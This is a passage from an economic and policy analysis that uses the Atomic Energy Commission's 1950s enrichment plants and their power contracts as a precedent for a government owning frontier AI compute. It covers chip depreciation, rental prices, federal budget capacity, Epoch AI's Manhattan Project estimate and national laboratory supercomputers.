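| Original commitment for 1983 | 3,165 MW | 1,940 MW | 735 MW |
| Commitment after release | 3,165 MW | 785 MW | 123 MW |
| Power the department expected to take | 1,752 MW | 785 MW | 123 MW |
| Price per kWh | 3.29 cents | 1.97 cents | 2.20 cents |
| Notice needed for a cut | 8 years | 5 years | 10 days, for up to 6 months |

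The department owed TVA a demand charge of 0.938 cents for each kilowatt-hour it left unused, or $116 million for leaving 1,413 megawatts unused for a year. It had paid $27 million in 1981 and $111 million in 1982, and the charges were expected to grow because the contracted amount of power rose each year until 1985. In 1984 the department expected to leave 2,271 of 3,786 megawatts unused and pay $217 million for them. Over the ten years to 1992 it planned to leave a third of TVA's contracted power unused, at a cost of $1.23 billion.

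OVEC and Electric Energy could agree to releases because they had other buyers for the power, and GAO reports that the releases saved the department about half a billion dollars. TVA had no other buyer for the department's power and expected a surplus of 1,800 to 4,000 megawatts every year until 1995. Forgiving the charge would have meant raising rates for its other customers, which TVA officials thought unfair. The department then tried to sell the power itself, to the government's oil reserve in Louisiana and to states including Alabama and Florida, but legal and technical barriers stopped it. TVA also said that the contract prohibited resale.

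TVA and the Energy Department both belonged to the federal government, so their dispute was about whether the cost would fall on the power companies that bought enrichment or on the households and factories of the Tennessee Valley.

The department had to give eight years' notice to cut its contracted power, which was further ahead than anyone could forecast demand. Until late 1981, its projections showed that it would need all of that power. It then gave notice of two cuts of 1,000 megawatts each, one starting in 1990 and the other in 1991. Each would save about $95 million a year. The special rates that Ohio now charges data centers rest on TVA's argument, but the customer knows the terms before anyone builds the equipment.

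### The plants close

Oak Ridge stopped enriching uranium in 1985. That year the Department of Energy also abandoned a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth after spending more than $2 billion on it. In the 1990s the government moved the two remaining diffusion plants, Portsmouth and Paducah, to a new corporation, USEC, which it sold to private investors in 1998. Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001. Paducah closed in 2013, after 61 years, and ended its contract with TVA. The plant had been TVA's largest customer, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *TVA Loses Largest Customer Leaving Future of Coal Plant Uncertain* (2013).

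The gaseous diffusion machinery could have kept working, but customers left because centrifuges needed about 5 percent as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. A state owner can therefore be left with a working plant it has no use for.

The government kept the land and responsibility for its contamination. The Department of Energy reports that the cleanup at Paducah draws about 12 megawatts, on a site whose four switchyards could once carry 3,000. The department has taken the last switchyard out of service and connected the site to a much smaller TVA substation. Brookfield's planned campus there will need new electrical equipment, even though the site once carried a larger load.

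### Who inherited the OVEC stations

The Energy Department gave OVEC notice in September 2000, and the contract ended on April 30, 2003. The utilities that owned OVEC then received all its power under their own 1953 agreement. They also took over the AEC's take-or-pay obligation, each paying its share of OVEC's fixed costs. According to Louisville Gas and Electric's *Verified Application of Louisville Gas & Electric Company for an Order* (2011), they must also pay for replacement equipment, retirees' benefits and, eventually, dismantling the stations.

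Costs rose as the stations aged. OVEC borrowed $365 million for pollution controls and planned to spend $80 million on switching Kyger Creek to a different coal. Its owners extended their agreement to 2026, partly to refinance that debt, and later to 2040, which cut annual debt payments by about 28 percent by spreading them over more years. The AEC's contract was meant to pay off the stations in 25 years, but the owners are now committed until the stations are about 85 years old. Subsidiaries of American Electric Power bear 43 percent of the costs, according to OVEC.

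In 2011 Louisville Gas and Electric called OVEC's power relatively cheap. Cheap natural gas then pushed down electricity prices, and several owners were soon paying more for OVEC's power than it was worth on the market. One of them, FirstEnergy Solutions, went bankrupt in 2018 and tried to drop its contract, but its successor kept the contract after litigation.

Ohio shifted much of the loss to the public in 2019, when House Bill 6 made electricity customers across the state cover the losses of three of OVEC's owners, including losses at Clifty Creek in Indiana. Supporters argued that the companies had built the stations at the federal government's request. Opponents, including the state's consumer advocate, objected that customers were subsidizing old coal plants that could not compete. FirstEnergy had corruptly spent about $60 million to get the law passed, mainly to rescue two nuclear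 stations, and a jury convicted the speaker of the Ohio House in 2023 for his role. Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but customers kept paying for OVEC, at a total of hundreds of millions of dollars, until another law ended the charge in August 2025.

The AEC's lenders were repaid, and the federal government withdrew on the terms it had signed. Half a century later, people who had no part in either decision bore the cost.

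### How long chips last on paper

AI chips are expected to last far less than half a century. Accounting rules require a company to spread a server's cost over the years it expects to use it, so that estimate strongly affects reported profits. Epoch AI's typical 1 GW site contains $30 billion of hardware, which is an expense of $5 billion a year if spread over six years and $10 billion a year if spread over three.

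The large companies lengthened their estimates of how long servers last in the early 2020s. Microsoft and Alphabet moved from four years to six, and Oracle from five to six. Meta adopted five and a half years from January 2025. Amazon had also moved to six, but in 2025 it went back to five for part of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. It also took a charge of about $920 million for retiring servers and networking equipment early.

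Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticized these estimates in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia's products now had a cycle of two to three years, and that the big companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answered that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they last that long in practice, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use.

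Burry's inference has a gap, because old chips can keep working after new ones come out. But Nvidia sells more chips if buyers think they will last. Neither side can settle the matter from experience yet, because companies bought most of their AI chips in the past three years and no really large fleet is five or six years old.

### What renters pay for old chips

Rental prices are better evidence, because a renter chooses between old and new chips. During the shortage of 2023, an hour on one H100 could cost as much as $8. By 2025 it cost around $2, partly because supply had caught up and faster chips had arrived. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that the price of one-year contracts then rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026, when the H100 was more than three years old.

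CoreWeave reported in 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5 percent of the original. Google executive Amin Vahdat said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. Both companies benefit from the belief that chips last, but the rise in rents also suggests that they do. It also shows how much a chip's value depends on demand. A slump in AI would probably lower the rent on old chips first, and faster than any accounting schedule allows for.

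Resale is a weaker guide. The largest owners seldom sell working chips, so second-hand prices mostly reflect small lots.

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 costs about 14 cents an hour, so an owner who can rent the chip out for $2, or even 50 cents, has good reason to keep it running. The owner has a reason to replace it if the site has no spare electricity, because a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same power. Old chips therefore stay in use longest when chips are scarce and power is plentiful, but data centers now have trouble getting either.

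### The parts that last

Land lasts indefinitely, as the new projects at Portsmouth and Paducah show. Buildings last for decades. Alphabet spreads the cost of its buildings over as long as 25 years, and Amazon over as long as 40. Power stations can last longer still. Most of the Shawnee plant is still running 70 years after TVA finished it, though the Joppa plant closed in 2022.

The useful life of the equipment between the power line and the chip is harder to estimate. A conventional data-center hall lacks the wiring and liquid cooling that AI cabinets need, and each new generation of chips may force the owner to replace pumps, pipes and transformers that still work. It would therefore be too optimistic to treat everything except the computers as permanent.

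### Fifty years against five

Suppose a government invests $100 billion in a plant that lasts 50 years. Replacing it as it wears out costs an average of $2 billion a year. If the same money goes into AI data centers, about $68 billion buys computing hardware and $32 billion buys everything else, using Epoch AI's proportions. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts fifty, the yearly cost is:

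68 / 5 + 32 / 50 ≈ $14.2 billion

That is seven times as much. The table covers a range of hardware lifetimes and includes a program of $425 billion, or 1.3 percent of today's GDP, the same share that the AEC's construction took between 1951 and 1956.

| Asset | Yearly replacement per $100 billion | Yearly replacement, $425 billion program | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant lasting 50 years | $2.0 billion | $8.5 billion | 0.03% |
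| AI sites, hardware lasting 8 years | $9.1 billion | $39 billion | 0.12% |
| AI sites, hardware lasting 6 years | $12.0 billion | $51 billion | 0.16% |
| AI sites, hardware lasting 5 years | $14.2 billion | $60 billion | 0.19% |
| AI sites, hardware lasting 3 years | $23.3 billion | $99 billion | 0.31% |

The AEC's construction spending peaked at 0.31 percent of GDP and fell to less than a quarter of that two years later. A state that owned AI data centers on the same scale would have to spend 0.19 percent of GDP every year just to maintain its capacity, or 0.31 percent if chips lasted only three years.

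Treating the diffusion plants as lasting 50 years is a little idealized, because the government spent $1.5 billion upgrading them in the 1970s and early 1980s. That was perhaps a quarter of their original cost after inflation, although it also added 60 percent more capacity. The Atomic Energy Commission's accounts give an upper limit on earlier spending at its production plants. From fiscal 1957 to 1964 the commission spent $2.9 billion on all construction, of which at least $1.4 billion enlarged its research facilities. It therefore spent at most $185 million a year on production plants that had cost about $5.4 billion, or 3.4 percent of their cost. Even that upper limit is a quarter of the annual rate for chips that last five years.

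A cut in demand would also save a state that owned AI data centers less than it saved the AEC. Using 40 percent less electricity would have cut the full cost of enrichment in the AEC's 1970 design by about 15 percent. The same cut would reduce the full cost of an AI data center by about 3 percent, and the chips would lose value whether or not anyone used them.

But the owner of short-lived machines can get out sooner. The Energy Department had to give TVA eight years' notice to stop buying power, while a government that stopped buying chips would finish writing off nearly all of them in five or six years. It would still have the buildings and any long-term power contracts, and a 20-year lease like OpenAI's at Portsmouth spans about four generations of chips.

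### Old chips and better new ones

People who argue that chips last longer point out that a chip no longer fit for training the largest models can still answer users' questions, run smaller models or do scientific work. The rental evidence supports them, and a government has plenty of such work. If it moved old chips to less demanding jobs and used them for eight years, the yearly cost per $100 billion invested would fall from $14.2 billion to $9.1 billion, which is still more than four times that of the 50-year plant.

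The other reply is that each new generation of chips does more computing per dollar, so replacing the same capacity costs less than the original purchase. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar improves by roughly 30 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 3.7 over five years. A government that wanted only to keep the same amount of computing could replace $68 billion of hardware for about $18 billion after five years and $5 billion after ten. All the replacements together would cost about $25 billion, less than the original hardware. For a fixed task, such as running a particular model for federal agencies, this is a strong answer to the table.

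Even the yearly replacement bill in the table would be too small for a state that wanted to own the most advanced computing capacity. Better chips would lower the cost of maintaining a fixed amount of computing, but the amount used in the largest training runs has been growing much faster than chips improve. That can't continue for long. If the growth slowed to a doubling every year, staying level with the leading companies would still take 32 times as much computing after five years, at nearly nine times the original cost.

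## Whether the federal government could pay

The federal government could pay for a very large AI training site, or for as much computing as one leading AI company uses, without a new tax. Matching the five hyperscalers would cost almost as much each year as the defense budget, and would require either a very large tax increase or deficits as large as those the country has run only in major crises and wars. The AEC's expansion was much smaller relative to the federal budget of its day, and Congress paid for nearly all of the military buildup it was part of with taxes.

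### Five ways to put up the money

The AEC mostly used appropriations. Congress gives an agency authority to spend, and the cost is added to the deficit as the agency pays its bills, which can be years later for a construction program. This suits a one-time project such as building a plant. Chips need replacing every few years, so an agency that owned them would have to return to Congress repeatedly for money, and Congress often passes appropriations late. This year it faced a December 11 deadline to fund the government (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*).

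The federal government borrows to cover spending that taxes don't. The Treasury normally borrows for the government as a whole, so specific bonds can't be matched to specific plants. Congress can also let an agency with paying customers borrow in its own name. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, sells bonds backed by its power revenue, up to a legal limit of $30 billion. Its spending, minus what its customers pay, still counts toward the federal deficit.

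A long purchase contract spreads the cost over the years of delivery, as the AEC's contract with OVEC did. This eases the budget less than it seems to, because an agency needs authority from Congress for what it promises to pay. That requirement is why the AEC's liability to OVEC was limited until 1953. Current budget rules also treat a lease that runs for more than 75 percent of an asset's useful life as a purchase, with the full cost recorded at the start. For a chip that lasts five years, the rule covers any lease longer than three years and nine months. A contract for computing as a service, in which the company keeps control of the machines, might avoid the rule.

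Loans and guarantees have the smallest effect on the deficit. Since a 1990 law, the budget has recorded the loss the government expects over a loan's life instead of the money it lends. If the government had given the $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia gave for the Portsmouth campus and expected to lose 10 percent, the recorded cost would be $10.5 billion, though the actual loss could be ten times that. Changes in these estimates can raise or lower the deficit without any cash changing hands. According to The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026), the official deficit narrowed in 2025 only because the Treasury recorded tighter limits on student loans as a cut in spending.

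The government can also buy shares in a company, then collect dividends or sell the shares later. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, using money it had already promised the company, mostly as grants. A minority stake is much cheaper than owning the machinery, but it leaves the company's managers in charge of that machinery.

The federal government is also already paying part of the private bill through the tax code. The Fiscal Times (2025) reports that corporate tax collections fell by $77 billion, or 15 percent, in fiscal 2025, partly because a new law let companies take larger deductions for some investments. The deductions are open to every industry, and nobody has published a figure for AI alone, but when a hyperscaler buys chips, the Treasury gives up revenue and receives no ownership in return.

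### How Congress paid in the 1950s

The AEC's payments peaked at $1.93 billion in fiscal 1954. That was 2.7 percent of federal outlays, which totaled $71.9 billion that year according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Federal government expenditures* (2025). The same share of last year's federal spending would be about $200 billion.

More than half of the AEC's spending in fiscal 1953 went into plants and equipment. A declassified AEC report in ICAAD's archive puts total spending at $1.79 billion, and a letter in the same archive puts operating costs at $716 million. That leaves just under $1.1 billion for plants and equipment, which is close to the $1.13 billion of construction costs in the AEC's accounts.

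The AEC was a small part of a large military buildup. National defense spending rose from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950 to $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953, according to GovInfo's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*. Even in its peak year, the AEC accounted for only about 4 percent of defense spending. In his last budget message, Truman proposed devoting about 73 percent of the next year's spending to six national security programs, including atomic energy (Truman Library, 1953).

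Truman wanted to fund the Korean War from taxes and mostly succeeded. Congress raised taxes in September 1950, January 1951 and October 1951. The corporate tax rate rose from 38 percent to 52 percent, and for a few years companies also paid a 30 percent tax on profits above their normal level. Federal receipts rose from $39 billion in fiscal 1950 to $70 billion in fiscal 1953, and corporate income tax receipts doubled.

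Over the four fiscal years from 1951 to 1954, receipts covered about 99 percent of outlays. This makes the tax policy look slightly better than it was, because the first tax increases took effect before most of the spending and produced a $6 billion surplus in 1951. The government then ran a $6.5 billion deficit in 1953, less than 2 percent of GDP. Inflation also helped by raising incomes and therefore tax payments.

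Congress levied no tax specifically for uranium enrichment, so there is no way to tell how much of the AEC's money was borrowed. But annual federal receipts grew by $30 billion, and the AEC's whole budget was less than a fifteenth of that increase. In the 1952 letter at the Truman Library, Truman also told the Senate that the expansion probably wouldn't raise total fiscal 1953 spending above his original budget, given how Congress was treating other spending bills.

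Taxes came down again after the war ended. In his budget message for fiscal 1955, Eisenhower said that he was returning the year's savings to the public as tax cuts, and that the cuts were substantially larger than the expected deficit. He could therefore have balanced the budget by leaving taxes alone. The AEC was spending more than ever, but this evidently did not prevent the tax cuts.

### The budget in 2026

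The government has much less room in its budget today. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). Defense spending was $917 billion.

| | Fiscal 1954 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal outlays | $72 billion | $7.40 trillion |
| Outlays as a share of GDP | 19% | 23% |
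| Defense spending | $49 billion | $917 billion |
| Defense as a share of outlays | 69% | 12% |
| Net interest as a share of outlays | 7% | 14% |
| Deficit as a share of GDP | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Publicly held debt as a share of GDP | just under 60% | about 100% |

Deficits of 6.2 percent of GDP are unusual. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) cites an analysis by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, that found an average deficit of 3.8 percent over the past 50 years. It also found that the government has matched or exceeded last year's figure only eight times since 1946, all in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or since the pandemic began.

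Net interest cost $1.05 trillion, more than defense did. Other published figures are higher because they are based on different definitions of interest. Burns's $1.36 trillion, for example, includes interest the government pays to its own trust funds.

The outlook is worse. In February, CBO (2026) projected a deficit of 6.7 percent of GDP in 2036, with interest costs doubling to $2.1 trillion. The actual 2026 deficit was about $140 billion higher than the $1.85 trillion CBO had expected, largely because the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs and the Treasury had to refund $145 billion.

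Most of the budget is also hard to cut. Interest and mandatory programs such as Social Security and Medicare, which continue without a yearly vote, make up 75 percent of it (House Budget Committee, 2026). The remaining $1.9 trillion is split about evenly between defense and everything else Congress funds each year. In 1954, a president could take money for the AEC from the defense budget, which was more than two-thirds of federal spending.

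### Three sizes of program

The cost of a federal program depends mainly on how much computing it would own. The three cases below use Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, including the buildings, and spread the purchase evenly over three years.

The smallest is a single training site the size of Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus. It would draw 3.3 GW, about 2.9 GW of it for the servers, and cost $127 billion. Other estimates of the price per gigawatt put the site's cost between roughly $90 billion and $140 billion. If the government also had to build gas plants for the site at Portsmouth's prices, they would add about $12 billion.

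The second case is the entire capacity of one leading AI developer. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it kept growing at the pace of the previous two years, it would have about 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would cost $264 billion to build. Shortages of chips or power may have kept the real number below this extrapolation. The 2025 figure is firmer, and building that 1.9 GW would cost $84 billion. This is less than the single site in the first case, because planned sites have quickly outgrown the companies' existing computers.

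The third case is the $799 billion that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026. This is already a yearly figure, so it needs no conversion, but probably only about $650 billion of it is for AI.

| | AEC construction, fiscal 1954 | One training site | One developer's capacity | Five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $1.2 billion | $42 billion | $88 billion | $799 billion |
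| How long | six years in all | three years | three years | every year |
| Share of federal outlays | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Share of defense spending | 2.5% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 87% |
| Share of the deficit | about 100% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 40% |

The last two rows can mislead. The AEC's construction was as big as the whole federal deficit in 1954, but only because the government had almost balanced its budget. A program today can look small next to the deficit because the deficit is large. Share of outlays is the fairest of the three measures, and both smaller cases take a smaller share than the AEC's construction did.

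After the third year, owning and running the servers would still cost about $25 billion a year for the single site and $51 billion for the developer's capacity, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. That is more than half of the yearly cost of building them.

### Taxes, borrowing or cuts

Congress could fund the training site without raising taxes. The site would cost $42 billion a year, and defense spending grew by $48 billion in fiscal 2026 without a tax increase to pay for it. If Congress instead took the money from within the defense budget, it would have to cut the rest of that budget by about 5 percent, which would be hard on the armed services but has happened before.

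The developer's capacity is harder to fit into the federal budget. At $88 billion a year, it would cost about as much as last year's increase in Social Security payments. Borrowing the money would raise the deficit from 6.2 to 6.5 percent of GDP. Interest on the full $264 billion, at 4.5 percent, would be about $12 billion a year. Unless the government repaid the debt within about five years, it would still be paying interest after scrapping the first chips. It could instead raise tax receipts by 1.6 percent or cut the non-defense programs that Congress votes on each year by about 9 percent. All three options are feasible, but borrowing is by far the most likely because Congress has paid for most new spending that way in recent years.

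This assumes the government would stop at 6 GW. To keep up with a company that doubled its capacity every year, it would have to buy another 6 GW the next year, for $264 billion, and 12 GW the year after. The first purchase would take 3.6 percent of federal outlays, a larger share than the AEC's entire spending at its peak. The second would cost more than half as much as the defense budget. A program that starts well within the government's means can therefore exceed them in two or three years.

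Matching the hyperscalers would require a major budget change from the start. If the government borrowed the $799 billion, the deficit would rise to about 8.7 percent of GDP, a level the country has reached since the Second World War only after the 2008 crisis and during the pandemic. Each year's borrowing would also add about $36 billion to annual interest payments for as long as the debt lasted. Spending cuts could not cover the $799 billion, since all the non-defense programs that Congress must fund by a yearly vote cost only about $1 trillion. Taxes could cover it if receipts rose by 15 percent. That would equal about 2.5 percent of GDP, a little over half of the increase Congress passed for the Korean War.

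There is a good economic argument that even this is less daunting than it sounds, because the country is already spending the $799 billion. If the government took over the companies' purchases, demand for steel, turbines and chips would not rise, and shareholders and lenders would have the money to buy Treasury bonds instead. The obstacle is political, since Congress would have to take on a cost that private investors now bear voluntarily.

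In the two smaller cases, by contrast, a federal site would compete with the hyperscalers for scarce equipment, and the extra demand could raise prices for everyone, including the government.

Presidents do ask for sums on this scale. Trump has called for close to $500 billion more in defense spending, The Business Times reports, which would pay for the developer's capacity almost twice over in one year. But in the same article, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, says economic growth alone can't plausibly stabilize the debt. A new program would add to a deficit that already needs cutting.

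### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of what such a program could buy in July 2025, calculating how large an AI model it could train by the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks, and that money and political support would not run short.

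Epoch AI's estimate starts from the Apollo share, $244 billion a year for three years. It allots 80 percent of that to hardware and assumes that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing every year. If the chips spent 100 days on one training run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations.

Epoch AI checked this against the trend in Nvidia's sales, which implied that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway. That would buy the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Epoch's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two estimates. A run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4 and would arrive roughly two years ahead of schedule.

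The agreement between the two methods implies that if private companies were going to spend as much as Apollo's share of GDP anyway, government money would add little and most of the acceleration would come from pooling the chips. Epoch AI makes the same point in a note and estimates that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and move it forward by about a year.

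Spending since then has made this point much stronger. A program with Apollo's share of GDP would now equal only 40 percent of what Americans invest in AI and data centers each year, and one with the Manhattan Project's share would equal 20 percent. At either scale, the government would be one large buyer among several in 2026. It could still have the most computing of anyone if it also took over the companies' chips, but that would depend more on ownership than on money.

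The estimate looks weakest on electricity. Epoch AI calculated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, which gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply for about $8 billion. But at Epoch's later price of $44 billion per gigawatt, three years of Apollo-scale spending would buy 16 or 17 GW of servers. Part of the gap may come from the 40 percent utilization rate, which the power estimate also assumes. Chips that reach only 40 percent of their theoretical speed still draw most of their rated power, so multiplying the load by 0.4 would make it far too low. Without that factor, the estimate would be 18.5 GW.

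The price of power has risen too. The gas plants planned for Portsmouth will cost three to four times as much per gigawatt as Epoch AI assumed, and even with federal help that campus isn't due to reach full load until 2032. Epoch AI proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put federal orders ahead of private ones. That would help, but a single site with 16 GW by the end of 2027 still looks out of reach. A program that split the training run among many existing sites would have a better chance.

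Epoch AI raised several other doubts, including that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and that developers need months of smaller test runs before each big one. It said it was not recommending the project. Its central claim about cost has held up well. A national program could buy an enormous amount of computing for a smaller share of GDP than Apollo took, but doing so would no longer secure a lead.

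### Income from the computing

All of these figures are gross costs, which are an incomplete measure of affordability because a government that owned data centers could rent them out to offset its spending. The AEC's uranium went into weapons and brought in no revenue, but companies pay billions of dollars for AI computing.

Chip rents give a rough idea of how much this matters. One gigawatt of servers can run about 700,000 H100s. If renters used them 70 percent of the time, the owner would need to charge about $1.97 an hour per chip to cover the gigawatt's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. The table applies three rents to a 6 GW program, which would cost $51 billion a year.

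| Rent per H100-hour | When | Yearly result for 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | March 2026 | $10 billion profit |
| $1.70 | October 2025 | $7 billion loss |
| $1.00 | a hypothetical slump | $25 billion loss |

The calculation uses the rent on an old chip and the cost of a site full of newer ones, so the exact break-even point is uncertain, but the pattern would be similar for any chip. In ordinary conditions the net cost is a fraction of the gross cost and may be negative, so the objection is largely right. The risk comes from changes in rents, which rose by more than a third between October and March.

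A state owner would bear those swings itself, as the Energy Department did when its enrichment customers left in the 1980s. Private owners can absorb a bad year with income from other businesses, and their shareholders agreed to the risk. Yet even their finances are stretched. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports analysts' forecasts that capital spending would take nearly all of the four largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, and that they would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate.

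The shortfall may be larger. If the $1.8 trillion includes 2026, the companies' own forecasts for this year leave only about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 together. Annual spending would then have to fall by a quarter, while most other forecasters expect it to rise.

A cash shortfall doesn't prove that the data centers lose money. A company that doubles its capacity every year pays for next year's sites out of this year's income, so it would run short of cash even if every finished site were profitable. If the government built data centers as fast, the same shortfall would add to its deficit, and voters would see it years before they saw any return.

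The government's one financial advantage is that it can borrow more cheaply than any company. Borrowing $264 billion at a rate one percentage point lower would save $2.6 billion a year, but a fall of about 10 cents in the hourly rent would cancel that saving.

How much of the income a government would collect depends on why it wanted the computers. If it leased them to OpenAI or Google, it could recover most of the cost, but it would mainly be financing the same private industry that exists now. If it kept them for defense, public research or safety testing, it would get little or no rent and would have to count the full $51 billion as a cost, as the AEC did with its uranium. The objection is therefore strongest for leasing, which would do the least to change who uses frontier compute.

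## Whether the government could own and run frontier compute

The AEC owned its enrichment plants and all the uranium they produced, but it hired companies to run the plants and bought electricity for them. Owning an industry can therefore mean owning its plants, its power supply, or its output, or running the plants, and a government can do any of these without the others. In AI, these roles are often already split among different organizations.

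### What the AEC owned

The AEC owned the plants and the enriched uranium because the 1946 law allowed nobody else to. It owned none of the power stations, though the federal government owned Shawnee through TVA.

Union Carbide ran the Oak Ridge and Paducah plants under contract, and Goodyear Atomic, a subsidiary of the tire company, ran Portsmouth. The AEC decided how much uranium to make, covered the running costs and paid each contractor a fee. The companies supplied managers and engineers but put in no capital and took none of the uranium. Martin Marietta replaced both contractors in the mid-1980s, and the government kept ownership of the plants.

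The AEC could hire Goodyear, which had never enriched uranium, because the government controlled the process, including the barrier design, and could give it to any competent company.

Contractors also helped with decisions that an owner might be expected to make itself, such as where to build. According to History Associates, AEC officials once told a senator the likely site of a reactor project too early, and Congress held a hearing after the choice changed. For the South Carolina reactors, the AEC had Du Pont rank the candidate sites and appointed a separate committee to check the company's work.

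The AEC tried to own less as it grew. The Manhattan Project had built and governed towns at Oak Ridge and at Richland, Washington. By 1950 the AEC had decided to build only near existing communities so it would never have to run another town.

Government ownership of the product is the hardest part of the 1950s enrichment arrangement to apply to an AI site. The site produces computing time, and the valuable result is a trained model, which is a file that its owner can copy and move. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and keep the models. A government that owned the machines would have no claim on the models unless its contracts gave it one.

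### The federal AI machines

The AEC's arrangement survives in the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories. The department owns them, and contractors run all but one. Several already operate very large supercomputers, so the government would not have to create a new organization to run AI machines.

The newest is Lux, at Oak Ridge, which has just over 4,000 AMD GPUs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs it for the department, and AMD invested in it alongside the government. Half of its computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump started in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The other half is for paying users, including AMD, which will use some for development and testing. Other partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, and each node has eight GPUs.

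Lux ranked 14th on the November 2026 Top500 list of supercomputers, but it is small by the standards of AI companies. At the precision commonly used for AI training, it matches roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 170 times as many.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026). Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

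The largest plan is at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago. The lab's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from October 2025, announced Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and a smaller machine, Equinox, with 10,000. 3DTested, a hardware site, reports a load of 200 megawatts for Solstice, one-fifteenth of what the old Paducah plant drew. The figure is plausible for 100,000 chips drawing about a kilowatt each, plus the equipment around them.

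Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still lists both machines as "in the planning stages". In July 2026 the laboratory asked companies how to build and finance a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center. According to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, the center, like Solstice, would have 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the anchor partner. It is therefore probably Solstice under another name or a successor.

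Argonne wants private investors to provide at least $6 billion in the first 18 months and hopes to mostly avoid using taxpayers' money, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Partners could help pay for the center or reserve part of its capacity. The laboratory also asked for advice on who should govern the center and how to allocate its computing capacity.

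If each Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 Blackwell chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI has grown quickly since.

| | Plant and machines | Electricity | Operator | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC diffusion plants, 1950s | AEC | bought from TVA and private utilities | Union Carbide, Goodyear Atomic | all to the AEC |
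| Lux, Oak Ridge | federal site, AMD co-invests | bought from TVA | the laboratory, for the Energy Department | half for federal science, half sold |
| Argonne's planned center | federal site, mostly private money | not announced | not settled | shared with partners |
| Portsmouth campus, 2026 plan | SB Energy owns the buildings | gas plants of disputed ownership | SB Energy | to OpenAI |

### The argument from the AEC, premise by premise

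The case for repeating the AEC's model with frontier compute depends on five claims.

1. The federal government once owned an industry that weighed as heavily on the country as AI computing does.
2. It could afford to do so again.
3. It could hire people to run the sites.
4. The machines would hold their value long enough to be worth buying.
5. The government would be the main customer.

The 1950s enrichment expansion is a sound precedent for electricity but a weaker one for capital, because AI already takes a much larger share of GDP. A more recent precedent may help advocates more, since public ownership of the leading machines was normal until a few years ago. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in 2019 and about 15 percent by 2025. Over the same period, companies' share rose from under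 40 percent to about 80 percent. The real shift was probably larger, because companies publish less about their machines.

Public owners fell behind because companies bought so much computing capacity. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The AEC had no private competitors to catch up with because it inherited a monopoly on uranium enrichment.

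The federal government could afford one large training site or one developer's current capacity, but matching the hyperscalers would require a major change to the federal budget.

Hiring people to run the buildings looks manageable, since cloud companies and specialist developers already do it for customers and the national laboratories do it for the government. But a company capable of running a frontier site would usually have a competing business. Goodyear and Union Carbide ran enrichment plants without this conflict, because Goodyear made tires and the law barred Union Carbide from enriching uranium on its own account. Google or Microsoft would be running the government's machines while using its own to compete with the government.

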